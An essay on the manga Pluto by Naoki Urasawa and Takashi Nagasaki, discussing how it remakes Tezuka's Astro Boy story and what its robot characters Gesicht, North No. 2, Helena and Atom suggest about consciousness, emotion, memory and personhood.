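# Takashi Nagasaki and the robot minds of Pluto: consciousness, emotion and personhood

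## How Nagasaki and Urasawa remade Tezuka's robot story

*Pluto* is a Japanese comic, or manga, by the artist Naoki Urasawa and the writer Takashi Nagasaki. It ran in the magazine *Big Comic Original* from September 2003 to April 2009, and its 65 chapters fill eight volumes. It retells "The Greatest Robot on Earth", an episode of *Astro Boy*, a series about a boy robot drawn by Osamu Tezuka (1928–1989) between 1952 and 1968. Urasawa and Nagasaki turned Tezuka's adventure into a murder mystery in which the detective, the killer and many of the victims are robots. These robots dream, marry, make music, grieve and hate, and some pass for human even to sensors.

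Such characters raise questions about consciousness and personhood. A being is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Personhood is the standing of a being whose interests, rights and responsibilities count as a person's do. A society can grant personhood by law while knowing nothing about consciousness, and the society in *Pluto* has done roughly that.

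In *Pluto*, Mont Blanc, a much-loved Swiss robot, dies in a forest fire, and someone murders Bernard Lanke, a defender of robot rights, in Germany. The killer has left makeshift horns beside both heads. Gesicht, a robot detective at Europol, connects the cases and learns from Brau 1589, a robot in prison for killing a human, that the killer is hunting the seven most advanced robots in the world, each powerful enough to serve as a weapon of mass destruction. Gesicht is one of the seven, as was Mont Blanc. North No. 2, Brando and Hercules are the next to die. The investigation leads to Pluto, a war machine into which the Persian scientist Abullah has put the mind of a gentle robot called Sahad. Gesicht overpowers Pluto but refuses to destroy him, and dies soon afterwards when a robot child sent by Abullah attacks him. Epsilon, the sixth of the seven to die, also spares Pluto once, and is killed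 when he hesitates at their second encounter. Abullah himself turns out to be a robot who woke with a dead man's hatred and believed he was that man. In Japan, Professor Tenma uses Gesicht's memory chip to revive Atom, the boy robot, whom Pluto had left lifeless. Atom and Pluto fight, make peace and go down together into a volcano in the United States of Thracia, where Abullah has planted a bomb that could wipe out mankind. They fail to disarm it. Pluto throws Atom clear and, as Burnham's reference article *Pluto* (2021) recounts, gives his life to freeze the eruption.

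### What Tezuka wrote and what changed

Tezuka's original ran from June 1964 to January 1965 and takes up 178 pages, according to *From Astro Boy to Pluto* (Eisenbeis, 2023). A sultan who dreams of ruling the world has a masked scientist, Dr. Abullah, build Pluto, the strongest robot on Earth, and sends him to destroy the next seven strongest. Atom, known to English readers as Astro Boy, fights Pluto to a draw, persuades himself that he needs a million horsepower instead of a hundred thousand, and gets the upgrade. Pluto starts to question his programming and develops a conscience, which Comics Review's *Astro Boy volume 3* (2016) describes as the turn nobody expects. On Eisenbeis's reading, Atom's kindness saves the day, rather than his extra horsepower.

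*Jason Thompson's House of 1000 Manga* (Thompson, 2012) reports one of Nagasaki's few recorded comments on this source. In notes at the back of the eighth volume, he described the story as Tezuka's attempt to put more fighting into *Astro Boy* so that it could compete with *Tetsujin 28-go*, a rival robot manga by Mitsuteru Yokoyama. *New take on an old tale*, a December 2004 review in The Japan Times, explains that the rival appealed to boys because it let them imagine owning a giant remote-controlled robot that could beat up anyone else's. Unlike a remote-controlled robot, which needs no mind, Tezuka's fighters can think for themselves. At least one also has scruples, since Epsilon agonises over whether he may kill Pluto by an underhand method.

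Tezuka's robots already had feelings before Urasawa and Nagasaki remade the story. Baba (2007), in *Japan Spotlight*, found it particularly noteworthy that the new manga gave robots emotions such as pain and the fear of death, but this overstates the break with Tezuka. The remake differs more in how long and how closely the reader follows a robot's thoughts and feelings.

Gesicht is the clearest case. In the English translation of Tezuka's story he is "Gerhardt", a German investigator who breaks apart in Pluto's grip within ten pages of his first appearance. The Comics Journal's *Pluto and Doubling* describes the old design as having a helmet-like head, prismatic eyes and gun barrels in the chest. His body was the shining gold of a special alloy called zeronium. The new Gesicht is made of the same alloy but wears artificial skin over it. He is a balding, middle-aged man with a big nose and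 an affectionate wife, Helena, and a reader who does not know Tezuka first sees him sleeping, dreaming and going to work. He announces that he is a robot only during an arrest, when he reshapes his left hand into a gas gun, and by then the reader has taken him for a man with an inner life.

He also supplies the point of view. Baba contrasts Tezuka's opening, which recounts events that happened somewhere at some time, with Urasawa's, which is set in a present where each new killing yields a fragment of evidence and the reader has to work alongside the detective. Tezuka's plot ran like a tournament, so readers only needed to know how strong each contestant was. Urasawa's murder inquiry has to establish who the victim was, who loved him and who might have wanted him dead. The Japan Times noted early on that six of the robots receive, one by one, a story that the original had only hinted at.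 Atom, Tezuka's hero, does not appear until the end of the first volume, and Thompson remarks that he has become a mystery himself, a child whose abilities and intentions nobody can be sure of.

The robots' reasons for fighting changed as well. Eisenbeis points out that none of Tezuka's robots has a personal stake in the contest; Pluto kills because his master orders it and his builder designed him for it. In the remake, the motive is bereavement rather than the sultan's vanity. Sahad, a botanical robot, had begun to grow plants in the Persian desert before an invasion devastated it, and Abullah's family died in the same war. Pluto's violence therefore has a history that a detective can uncover. Abullah joined Sahad's mind to Pluto's body, and the two were at odds from that day.

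*Pluto* loses some of Tezuka's tone. Thompson agrees with the critic Gorot Yamada, who wrote in an essay for the sixth volume that *Pluto* shows less cruelty and eroticism than *Astro Boy*, and that this may be a minor weakness. Tezuka also put slapstick next to death scenes, while Urasawa and Nagasaki are serious nearly all the time.

### Rights, families and a war

Legal standing for robots was also Tezuka's idea. In *Astro Boy*, robots have limited rights, which win Atom his freedom from a circus. In *Pluto*, the International Robot Laws grant robots equal rights. These laws are recent, and Comic Pusher (2013), a comics blog, observes that the manga touches only lightly on the movement behind them. They still matter to the plot, because Junichiro Tasaki, who created them, and Lanke, who also worked on them, are both murdered.

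Robots in this society hold ordinary jobs and marry. Mont Blanc works for the Swiss forestry service, North No. 2 is butler to a blind composer, and there are robot police officers and, until his murder, a robot judge. Brando, a Turkish wrestler, has a robot wife and five human children, and Thompson quotes a robot who says he took "a hint from the humans" and got children. Much of this begins as imitation, with robots copying human behaviour such as eating or crying before it is clear that they feel anything. Baba sees not only imitation in the robots' family lives but also a painful tenacity in clinging to life.

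Robots are equal in law, but some people still treat them with contempt. A Tokyo police superintendent insults Atom throughout a joint investigation. Gesicht finds a man beating a robot, and Thompson describes the man as having no special hatred of robots, but working off his temper as he might by crushing a soda can. There is also an organised hate group called KR, whose members wear white robes and pointed hoods modelled on those of the Ku Klux Klan. KR assassinates the robot judge and plans to use a secret about Gesicht to turn the public against all robots.

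The secret is that he has killed a human being. Almost everyone in the story believes this is impossible, because every robot's mind contains rules against it, similar to science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. These rules are separate from the International Robot Laws, which give robots equal rights. The one publicly known exception is Brau 1589, who killed a human eight years before the story opens and has been in a correctional facility ever since. The belief reassures humans, but it is hard to reconcile with full personhood. If robots are unable to kill, they deserve no moral credit for their restraint, and laws that hold persons responsible for killing have little application to them. Once a robot does kill, the authorities have to decide whether to treat the killing as a defect or a crime.

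The 39th Central Asian War further strains the belief. Some years before the murders, the United States of Thracia accused the Persian king, Darius XIV, of building "robots of mass destruction". A team of inspectors, the Bora Survey Group, found a graveyard of broken robots under his palace but no proof of the charge. Thracia and its allies invaded anyway. Gesicht, Mont Blanc, North No. 2, Brando and Hercules fought on their side, Atom came as an ambassador of peace, and Epsilon refused to take part. Officially, the allied robots fought only other robots. Thompson asks whether they would not have killed people anyway by bombing and blowing things up. The manga suggests an answer in a flashback where an anguished Persian father confronts Gesicht on the battlefield. The ban on killing seems to cover only what a robot deliberately does to a human in front of it, which excludes much of what happens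 in war.

American and allied troops invaded Iraq in March 2003, half a year before the first chapter appeared. Critics agree that the manga's war parallels that invasion, but they disagree about the parallel's worth. The Comics Journal admires Urasawa's anger at the false claims about weapons and at the deaths of civilians. Thompson finds the allegory heavy-handed and rather safe. He recalls that Tezuka drew a story in 1967 in which Atom sacrifices himself to protect Vietnamese villagers from bombers that were openly American. *Pluto* is probably the tamer work as political comment. But the war adds to the robots' inner lives in a way that Tezuka's sultan never could, because it makes most of the seven great robots veterans with memories that will not fade. Baba points to Hercules, who tells Gesicht that he learned what it is to intend to kill when he saw mountains of robot corpses. Hercules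 has since been unable to destroy an opponent in the ring, and he wonders aloud whether robots are evolving.

### Nagasaki's share in the work

Takashi Nagasaki, born in 1956, joined the publisher Shogakukan as an editor in 1980 and was assigned to Urasawa when the artist was just starting out. He came up with the premise of *Pineapple Army*, which Urasawa drew in the 1980s, and then worked with him on the stories of *Master Keaton*, *Monster* and *20th Century Boys*. He was editor-in-chief of Shogakukan's magazine *Big Comic Spirits* when he left in 2001 to go freelance. Since then he has written manga and novels under his own name and several pen names. His public credit lagged behind his contributions, and according to Yatta-Tachi's *Billy Bat Vol. 1 Manga Review (Minor Spoilers)*, his name became steadily more visible from 1988 until *Pluto* listed him as co-author.

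It is harder to say what that credit covers. On its *Pluto* page, the English publisher VIZ Media first names Urasawa as the series' creator and later says he co-authored it with Nagasaki. A caption to Baba's article calls Nagasaki a producer, but he has declined that label, saying that his workload is that of a manga editor. Loo (2009) reported on a joint interview with the two men under the headline *Naoki Urasawa, Editor Discuss Latest Work, Billy Bat*, which does not name Nagasaki. Nagasaki says he has worked on every part of making manga except the drawing, and that how much he does depends on what the artist and the editor want. He has compared the writer of a manga to a screenwriter and the artist to the director, actors, cameras and music combined.

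If that comparison holds for *Pluto*, the robots' facial expressions and the silent panels around them are Urasawa's, while the events that cause those expressions could have come from either man. The credit does not attribute any character, chapter or line of dialogue to one of them alone. Critics tend to write "Urasawa" when they mean the pair, as Baba and The Comics Journal both do, so a critic's statement that Urasawa decided something is weak evidence that Nagasaki did not decide it.

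The two accounts of how the project began both credit Urasawa and Nagasaki. Urasawa, who had first read Tezuka's story at about the age of four, had been pitching the remake as a job for someone else. He told the *Daily Yomiuri* in February 2009, in an interview that Loo reported on, that Nagasaki was among the many people who urged him to draw it himself. The two then talked the story through, and the idea that came out of their discussions seemed "too good to let anybody else do". According to Baba, Takayuki Matsutani of Tezuka Productions, the company that manages Tezuka's work, said that Urasawa and Nagasaki together brought the company the idea of making Gesicht the main character. This was the most important change in the remake, and there is no record of which man thought of it first.

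Nagasaki and Urasawa still needed permission. In Tezuka's fiction Atom comes to life on 7 April 2003, and Urasawa wanted to mark the date, at first with a single short piece. Tezuka's son, Macoto Tezka, politely turned down the proposal in the winter of 2002 because a new *Astro Boy* television series and other events were already on the way, and he did not want to appear to be cashing in. Urasawa asked for a meeting to show sketches and explain the story. He and Nagasaki made their case in person on 28 March 2003, and Tezka agreed.

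As a condition, Tezka made Urasawa promise to tell the story in his own style instead of imitating Tezka's father. He also asked him to rethink the character designs. Urasawa replaced Tezuka's rounded, Disney-like figures with realistic ones and, as Burnham notes, designed the robots according to their function and social position. The most advanced robots look like people, while servants and others of low standing look like machines.

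## Gesicht, the detective whose memories were erased

Gesicht first appears in *Pluto* waking from a nightmare. Baba describes headlights racing along the centre line of an expressway at night, then a crash and spattering blood. In the second chapter, Gesicht goes for a maintenance check with Professor Hoffman, the scientist who built him, who asks whether he is still having dreams. *Futuristic Reflection on the Aftermath of Humanity* (Park, 2019) transcribes their conversation, in which Hoffman says science has proved that an artificial mind can have a subconscious, but that he seldom meets a robot who dreams. Hoffman treats the dreams as a curiosity, but they turn out to be what remains of Gesicht's memory of a killing he committed.

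### The holiday in Spain

Hoffman thinks Gesicht looks tired and, according to Astro Boy Online's *PLUTO 001*, suggests a holiday in Japan. Gesicht books the trip in the third chapter. In chapter 13, in the second volume, the travel agency's computer shows that he and his wife Helena booked and cancelled a trip to Japan two years earlier. Neither remembers it. They believe they instead spent a year in Spain on a study tour, and they lay out their snapshots to make sure. The Comics Journal reproduces one snapshot, which shows the two robots posing in a huge field of sunflowers.

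The longer Gesicht and his wife look at their holiday photographs, the less they trust them. Baba attributes this to the photographs being more specific than necessary, while Loveridge, in *Pluto Episode 3*, a review of the anime series that Netflix released in 2023, attributes it to how many there are. A couple with perfect recall has little need for holiday photographs, so whoever supplied these was probably thinking of how humans prove where they have been.

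Gesicht asks Hoffman to look for a fault in his mind, and Hoffman finds none. In a speech that Baba quotes, Hoffman then remarks that human memory is very convenient, because people could not go on living if they piled up bitter memories, so they forget. Robots' memories stay clear indefinitely, and "erasure is the only option open to them". If Gesicht has no fault and cannot forget, somebody has removed part of his past, and in the anime he tells Hoffman so. Hoffman confronts the Europol director, Schelling, who effectively confirms it and warns him to stop asking. The manga gives the motive before the end of its second volume. Gesicht's superiors have made a "huge investment" in him and want to keep him in service.

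In chapter 15 Gesicht swaps memory chips with the imprisoned Brau 1589, who skips the memory of Spain and finds the crime. Atom had already seen it earlier in the volume, when he met Gesicht and asked to read his chip. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Atom then excused himself to go to the bathroom, where he cried over what he had seen. He did not tell Gesicht. Burnham writes that Europol removed the data from Gesicht's memory banks, but if two other robots could read it, some trace must have stayed on the chip. Europol seems to have cut off Gesicht's access to the memory without destroying it.

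The third volume introduces outside evidence through Adolf Haas, a German trader and member of the hate group KR. The authorities have held his brother's body for three years. When Haas sees it, he realises that only a very rare weapon could have done such damage, and he comes to suspect a zeronium round fired by Gesicht.

Gesicht's memories return in fragments. In chapter 28, in the fourth volume, he has a fever dream in which he sees a Persian father he met in the war, and Atom turns into a dead robot child. Santos, reviewing the fifth volume for Anime News Network, says that the suppressed memories resurface there and shake Gesicht deeply. In the anime, according to The Cinemaholic, he remembers the full story only moments before he dies.

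### The child and the killing

Gesicht had once found a wrecked robot child in a dump, and the child reached out to him. A scrap dealer wanted money for the body, a scene that recurs in Gesicht's nightmares in the anime. Gesicht took the child home, and he and Helena raised it as their own. Gustafson (2013), in *An Exploration and Analysis of Humanity, Subjective Reality, and War*, compares the discovery to finding a living human child in a pile of corpses. Gustafson calls the child Robita, while The Cinemaholic uses Robito.

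Adolf's brother was a serial killer who preyed on robot children, and he kidnapped and destroyed this one. Gesicht tracked him down and killed him. Loveridge points out in *Pluto Episodes 4-5* that, in the anime, the man was unarmed and surrendering. Gesicht therefore killed him for revenge, not to defend himself or save anyone.

Europol replaced the memories of both spouses with the holiday in Spain. Gustafson says it did this to protect its investment and because news of the killing would have shaken society. The killing took place three years before the story and the cancelled trip two years before it, so a false year in Spain would cover the time between them. Helena had killed nobody, but she also lost the memory of her child, presumably because she would otherwise have asked her husband where the child was.

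The fourth and fifth volumes then bring Gesicht together with Adolf Haas, who has the most reason to hate him because Gesicht killed his brother. Haas grew up poor after his father lost his job to a robotic assembly line. His father stole a football for his sons, and a robot arrested him. Haas's brother later destroyed a robot to steal a tablet computer, which Haas used to study his way out of poverty. Once KR learns of the killing, it wants a public scandal more than Haas's private revenge, and it tries to murder Haas when he threatens to get in the way. Europol takes Gesicht off the Pluto case and assigns him to guard the Haas family.

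Haas tries to get rid of Gesicht, his bodyguard, by giving him a video that links Darius XIV, the former king of Persia, to the murders. Gesicht stays long enough to shield Haas from a second attack, and a cluster cannon damages Gesicht's body. According to TV Tropes, Gesicht then asks Haas how a person stops hating, because he wants to stop hating Haas's dead brother. Haas answers in tears that he does not know, but that he no longer wants to hate Gesicht.

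Gesicht dies in the sixth volume. *Book Review* (2022), a blog post on that volume, describes how he helps up a robot orphan who has been knocked over in a street in Samarkand. The child, Muhammad Ali, sells flowers and recognises a photograph of Sahad, whose mind is now in Pluto. This leads Gesicht to the Netherlands, where he finds Pluto and spares him against orders. Ali, a robot child much like Gesicht's own, then kills Gesicht with another cluster cannon. Burnham says that Abullah sent Ali, whereas TV Tropes says that Thracia's supercomputer, Dr. Roosevelt, had hacked him.

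### Brau 1589, the robot with no defect

Brau, the one robot publicly known to have killed a human, is held deep underground in Düsseldorf with a spear through his body. He finds the barricade in front of him funny. The authorities have examined his artificial mind and found no fault. In chapter 10, Atom asks Professor Ochanomizu, his guardian and the head of Japan's Ministry of Science, where the defect was. Ochanomizu replies that there was none and that Brau was perfect. Atom wonders aloud whether that is what it means to be human. TV Tropes suggests that the authorities have not destroyed Brau because they still hope to find an error and fear what it would mean if there were none.

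It would mean that they could not rely on any other advanced robot either. Park goes much further and concludes that a robot who kills has already evolved into a human, and that the perfect human being is a murderer. This does not follow, because a sound mind may be able to kill and still never do it, as is true of most people. Brau's clean examination shows at most that the ban on killing does not hold in every mind of his kind. Loveridge's account of the anime supports the same distinction. Professor Tenma, who built Atom, thinks that any successful imitation of a human being must have the capacity to hate, but a robot with that capacity may never use it.

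A clean examination does not make Brau responsible for the killing, though. A responsible agent acts for reasons, understands what he is doing and could have done something else if he had better reasons to. Nobody in the story has found out why Brau killed. His last act is easier to judge. In the final chapter he pulls out the spear, knowing this will kill him, and uses it to destroy Roosevelt, who had been working to exterminate mankind. A robot who can give up his life for a purpose can probably also be blamed for what he does.

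Gesicht's reasons are plain once his memory returns. He shot the man who had destroyed his child. Later he risks his life for that man's brother and spares Pluto, who has killed several of his fellow robots. Grief may have overloaded the safeguard in his mind and made him able to kill, but a mere malfunction would hardly be so selective. Many human legal systems treat a parent who kills in such circumstances as guilty, but less so than a cold-blooded murderer, and this seems the fairest verdict on Gesicht as well.

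The law in *Pluto* may already account for the possibility that a robot could kill a human. Simon & Schuster's text for the fifth volume quotes Article 13 of the Robot Laws, which forbids robots to harm or kill human beings. Legislators would not have needed this rule if they were certain that robots could not kill, unless they meant it for manufacturers.

In practice the authorities are inconsistent. They searched Brau for a fault, as they would any machine, and then locked him in a "correctional facility", as they would a criminal. They treated the killing Gesicht committed as a fault for a technician to fix, and sent him back to work. Gesicht's motive is clear and Brau's is obscure, so if either deserved a hearing, it was Gesicht. But Europol would have lost its best detective if he had gone to trial. The Haas family got no hearing either, and they received the body three years late.

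If someone hacked Ali, that person used him as a weapon and is to blame.

### Baba on memories that fade

In an essay of early 2007, Baba gave another account of what makes Gesicht human. He argued that the memories of the robots in *Pluto* fade with time, as human memories do, so they have to tell the past as a story. Telling it gives them a sense of time running from past to future. His main example was Gesicht poring over the photographs of Spain. Baba considered it very human that Gesicht tries to recollect instead of looking up the data, as an ordinary machine would.

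In a speech that Baba quotes in the same essay, Hoffman contradicts the first step by saying that robot memories stay clear. Elsewhere in the second volume, someone tells Gesicht that humans build monuments because they forget, a line quoted in a review by a reader called dngoldman. Burnham also says that robots in the story get offers to delete painful memories because such memories never fade. In fairness to Baba, only four of the eight volumes were out when his essay appeared, and the serial had more than two years to run. The story later reveals that Europol caused the blurring he took for natural forgetting, and that the photographs were fakes.

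Baba's point about storytelling is more convincing. Gesicht does turn his past into a story, but he does so as a detective, piecing it together from a booking, a corpse and a dream. Baba also noticed that these robots can revisit a memory and rethink what it means, and the later volumes support this. When Gesicht asks Haas how to stop hating, he no longer wants to feel as he did about the killing, though the facts of it have not changed.

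None of this requires memories to fade, and a sharp memory, if anything, makes it harder. Hoffman says that humans forget because they could not live otherwise. Gesicht cannot forget the truth once he recovers it, but he still spares Pluto.

### What Europol took

Whether Gesicht is the same person after the erasure depends on what makes anyone the same person over time. John Locke, in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, held that a person extends as far back as his consciousness of past actions. On this view, a man who permanently lost all memory of part of his life would be the same human being but no longer the person who had done those things. Gesicht does not meet this condition and so is not acquitted by it, because his memories were still on his chip, they troubled his sleep, and he eventually recovered them.

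Gesicht would probably be the same person even if he had recovered none of his erased memories. In 1785 Thomas Reid objected to Locke with the case of a boy who is flogged, becomes a young officer who remembers the flogging, and grows into an old general who remembers his first campaign as an officer but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Many later philosophers avoid this contradiction by basing identity on overlapping chains of memory, together with lasting traits and attachments. Gesicht keeps many of these, since he remembers the war, loves his wife, and stops in the street for a robot orphan.

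So the killing is still Gesicht's act, because forgetting a deed does not undo it. Courts have taken this view of human defendants. In 1959 an English appeal court ruled in the case of Guenther Podola, who had shot a policeman, that loss of memory alone did not make a man unfit to stand trial. Still, it would have been unfair to punish Gesicht while he knew nothing of the killing. He could not have felt sorry for it or explained why he did it, and that explanation was his best defence. Europol put him in that position, and for those years his superiors, who knew everything, bore more responsibility than he did. Once his memories begin to return, he can take some responsibility himself. He starts to do so with Haas, although The Cinemaholic notes that he does not admit to the killing.

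Hoffman's remark could be used to defend Europol. If humans need to forget in order to live, perhaps erasing Gesicht's memories was a mercy. Gesicht offers the widow of a robot policeman a similar mercy in the first chapter, telling her he can delete part of her data, and she refuses. Europol never gave Gesicht or Helena that choice. The erasure removed the memory of their child along with that of the crime, and Gesicht's nightmares continued.

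This also shows how little the robots' equal rights protect them. Gesicht and Helena could marry, adopt and keep their memories of a shared life only as long as Europol let them. The Conversation calls the robots second-class citizens whom humans still exploit, but Gesicht and Helena could not even complain, because they did not know that they had lost anything. A right to one's own memory would have to come before most others, because without it an employer can violate any other right and then erase the victim's memory of it.

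Nobody in the story gives Gesicht such a right. His superiors are furious when he refuses to destroy Pluto. Gustafson attributes their anger to a belief that robots exist only to carry out human orders. Gesicht decides to leave Europol, and Ali shoots him the same day.

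## North No. 2, Helena and Atom: robots who make music, grieve and hate

Gesicht looks like a middle-aged man, so people who meet him tend to assume he has human feelings. North No. 2 lacks that advantage because his body still carries the weapons he used in the 39th Central Asian War, four guns and two blades according to the fan-written wiki Tropedia. The person he most wants to convince is blind, bad-tempered and sure that machines feel nothing.

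### North No. 2 at the piano

North arrives in the fourth chapter as butler to Paul Duncan, a retired composer who lives in a mansion in Scotland. Duncan hates whatever he considers fake, which according to Astro Boy Online includes robots, copied sounds and artificial body parts. His house is full of electronic instruments, but he works at an old piano, on a piece he cannot finish. When North tries to help with it, Duncan dismisses him. North is still there the next morning, serving breakfast, and he soon goes back to the piano. He wants to learn to play, according to Women Write About Comics' *New to Manga*, because he finds Duncan's music beautiful and does not want to return to war.

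Duncan shouts that the piano is "not designed to be touched by a weapon of mass destruction" and that "your kind can't make music". Peter Wilkins, writing in the comics-studies collection *The Comics Grid. Year One* (Albertson, Baker and colleagues, 2012), finds both racism and a theory of art in these outbursts. Duncan separates "data" from "true feelings", and thinks that music must express something in the artist's mind. His objection is rude but reasonable. A player piano can get every note of a sonata right and have nothing to express. If North is only a very elaborate player piano, it would be a mistake to praise his feeling.

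North's disobedience is some evidence against that, since a machine that only did what pleased its owner would leave the piano alone when told to. But a robot could be stubborn without feeling anything, so North's nightmares are better evidence. Duncan has told North about his own bad dreams, which go back to a childhood illness. An unlicensed doctor cured him but warned him that he would go blind, and his mother, as he remembers it, left him for the rich man who then owned the mansion. One night Duncan finds North recharging and learns that he has nightmares too. North admits he killed tens of thousands of robots in the war, and says that every killing is "played back again and again in my artificial brain".

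Nobody was meant to witness North's nightmares, so they cannot be a butler's attempt to please. His memories have also made him want a different life, which a recording does not usually do to the machine that holds it. This is a reason to doubt that the nightmares are only playback, even though robots' memories do not fade. Urasawa draws wrecked machinery tumbling behind North's hands as he plays. Wilkins points out that the panels leave open whether the music calls up the killings or helps North work through them.

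North finally leaves, as ordered. Duncan gets no further with his piece and is about to take an axe to the piano when North comes back. North has been to Bohemia, Duncan's birthplace, to trace a melody that Duncan hums in his sleep. Duncan is furious that a robot has meddled in his nightmares. North tells him that his mother often sang the melody. She had never abandoned her sick child, but when she sensed his anger she could not explain what she had done. Duncan weeps and invites North to play the piano with him.

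The melody proves little about North's mind, since a patient human researcher could have found it and a tape recorder could have played it. In these chapters North mostly practises, listens and recovers somebody else's song, although Comic Pusher credits him with creating music. The discovery changes Duncan's mind because of what he learns about himself. He had been trying to produce the missing passage from his own genius, but it turns out to be a tune he heard as a child. His most personal music was therefore partly a copy, so he can no longer use copying to tell a robot's music from a human's. He had also condemned his mother without knowing her reasons, much as he condemned North, who had paid closer attention to him than anyone else had in years.

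Duncan stops relying on his argument that machines cannot feel, though he never refutes it. He and North spend a happier time together until the tornado that signals Pluto's arrival appears. North then leads the fight away from the mansion and dies.

### Helena and "Real Tears"

The manga's first mourner, the widow of the robot policeman in the first chapter, has a metal face that never moves and cannot cry. When Gesicht tells her of her husband's death, she remembers a little boy who "cried and cried for days" after his dog died, and says she now understands how the boy felt. The Comics Journal finds her reply to Gesicht's offer to erase her memories all the more moving because her face is so blank. Comic Pusher believes she reappears as the servant in Adolf Haas's house, where grief is causing her to break down. Nobody could accuse her of faking tears, but a skeptic could say that readers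 are projecting the grief onto her.

Because Helena looks human, a reader might suspect that her grief is only a convincing performance. Two months after Gesicht's murder, she travels to Tokyo with Professor Hoffman and pretends to be absorbed in the sights. Hoffman tells Professor Ochanomizu that he offered to erase some of her memories, but she answered that she "didn't want to lose a single memory of him".

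In Chapter 47, "Real Tears", which closes the sixth volume, Helena gives Gesicht's memory chip to Professor Tenma, Atom's creator. The Review Geek's *Episode 6* describes the anime's version of the scene. Helena hopes the chip will help Tenma find the real culprit, and she tells him about her overwhelming grief. He suggests that she try imitating human emotion, and she cries in his arms.

Helena was already grieving when Tenma, an expert on artificial minds, told her to imitate crying. She had spoken of her grief before he suggested anything, and had been hiding it by acting like a cheerful tourist. The crying gives her a way to express it, so his instruction is weak evidence that she is only imitating grief. She had also turned down an easy way to end the grief, which was to give up the memories that caused it. A robot that merely displayed grief would have had no reason to keep them.

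Could imitation also have produced some of Helena's grief? The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that people feel sorry because they cry, since the body reacts first and the emotion is the feeling of that reaction. Later experiments on facial expressions suggest that this effect is real but small. Even on James's view, crying can only create sorrow in someone who can feel what her body is doing. Imitation might deepen Helena's grief or teach her what to call it, but it could not give feelings to a machine that had none.

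Tenma also weeps in the anime. The reviewer at the blog Lost in Anime wonders whether he is crying for his dead son Tobio or for Atom, and one commenter doubts that the tears are genuine because Tenma seems manipulative. The commenter suspects Tenma of insincerity but doesn't question whether he can feel sorrow, whereas robots face both doubts. When Atom's sister Uran grieves for him in an earlier episode, some humans refuse to accept that an artificial mind can grieve at all, according to the same blog.

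### Atom, the failed copy

Tenma built Atom to replace Tobio, who had died in a car accident. In Tezuka's first story about him, Atom had no feeling for natural beauty and preferred geometric cubes to flowers. Urasawa and Nagasaki reversed this. The Comics Journal describes a dinner in chapter 39, soon after Tenma has brought Atom to life. Atom enjoys the food, talks about cleaning his room, and mentions a "really cool" picture of a butterfly in a book about insects. Tenma keeps cutting his meat and rejects him. Tobio never cleaned his room, had no interest in butterflies and did not like that food. Tobio also hated his father, who scolded him constantly, so a perfect copy would hate Tenma too.

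Tenma is right that Atom fails as a copy of Tobio, but Atom could still have a mind. His tastes differ from the boy's, so he is not only imitating Tobio. This does not prove that he has a mind, because an engineer could build a robot to be polite and tidy and to praise butterflies.

Gesicht, himself a robot, raises the question with Atom when they meet in Tokyo. He watches Atom eat ice cream with obvious pleasure and remarks that, by comparison, he must look as if he is only pretending to drink. In the dialogue that Park transcribes, Atom says that "after pretending all the time" he eventually understood what "delicious" means. He adds that he does not understand the sensation humans talk about, but can "kind of just feel it". Gesicht asks whether Atom really wanted another boy's new toy. He also asks whether Atom, on finding a snail in the rain, merely classified it as a mollusc of the family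 Helicidae or was excited to see a living thing.

Atom's answer about the ice cream is persuasive because he admits that he started by pretending and that his experience may differ from a human's. A robot built only to pass for a boy would just say that the ice cream was delicious. Nobody else can check Atom's report, but the same is true of a human child, who also learns the word "delicious" by copying adults. As Atom and Gesicht part, Atom waves until he is out of sight, and Gesicht finds himself "overcome with emotion".

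### Tenma's theory of awakening

Before the war, Tenma and Abullah tried to build a robot with a perfect artificial mind. Burnham explains that they programmed it with records of all six billion people on Earth. The robot could in principle take on any human personality, but it did not wake up. Comic Pusher describes its condition as formless balance. Presumably its inclinations cancelled out, leaving it no reason to do one thing rather than another. In the anime, Brau 1589 similarly says that the robot would not wake because it would lack a purpose.

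The remedy is to upset the balance by introducing a strong emotion, which Burnham calls an "emotional bias", so that some things matter to the robot more than others. Brau suggests hatred, sorrow or anger. According to *Book Review*, he also warns that no one can predict what sort of robot would wake.

Part of this is sound. Philosophers have long discussed Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient with damage to the front of the brain who kept his intelligence but lost the emotional signals that normally guide a choice. When offered two dates for his next appointment, the patient weighed them for nearly half an hour. A mind that knows everything about six billion people but cares about nothing might well have the same trouble choosing.

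But Tenma needs more than this, because an emotional bias can explain how a mind comes to choose without explaining why it experiences anything while choosing. It is also unclear how a sleeping mind can feel the emotion that is supposed to wake it. The story avoids this problem by taking the emotion from someone who was already awake. The mechanism also doesn't require a dark emotion, since great love or joy would bias the mind just as well.

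Tenma tells Ochanomizu that failure and "seething hatred" foster true artificial intelligence, and that "perfection is in the mind that makes mistakes". At a conference in Kimberley, he warns that robots can evolve only through sadness, anger, hatred and pain. Comic Pusher suggests that Tenma's own life may have shaped this opinion, because he made Atom out of anger and grief. Tenma also believes that his son hated him, which would give him a reason to think that hatred makes a mind real.

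Tenma's theory is first tested when Abullah dies in the war and Abullah's hatred wakes the sleeping robot. The robot is so convinced he is Abullah that sensors register him as human. According to Tropedia, Tenma considers an artificial mind that can lie to itself the highest achievement. By that standard, a robot who does not know he is a robot is Tenma's best work, while Atom is a failure because he was honest about his doubts over ice cream.

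### How Atom woke

After Pluto defeats Atom in the fourth volume, Ochanomizu repairs him but cannot wake him. Tenma explains that Atom, too, needs an emotional bias, and eventually supplies it by inserting Gesicht's memory chip. Burnham attributes the awakening to the hatred stored on the chip. Comic Pusher adds a second cause, the sadness that reached Atom from Epsilon as Epsilon died, and the title of chapter 54, "Burgeoning Grief", fits that account. The chip also held Gesicht's love for his wife and child, and his final conviction that nothing comes of hatred. Because Atom received all these feelings together, we can't tell from his revival whether hatred woke him.

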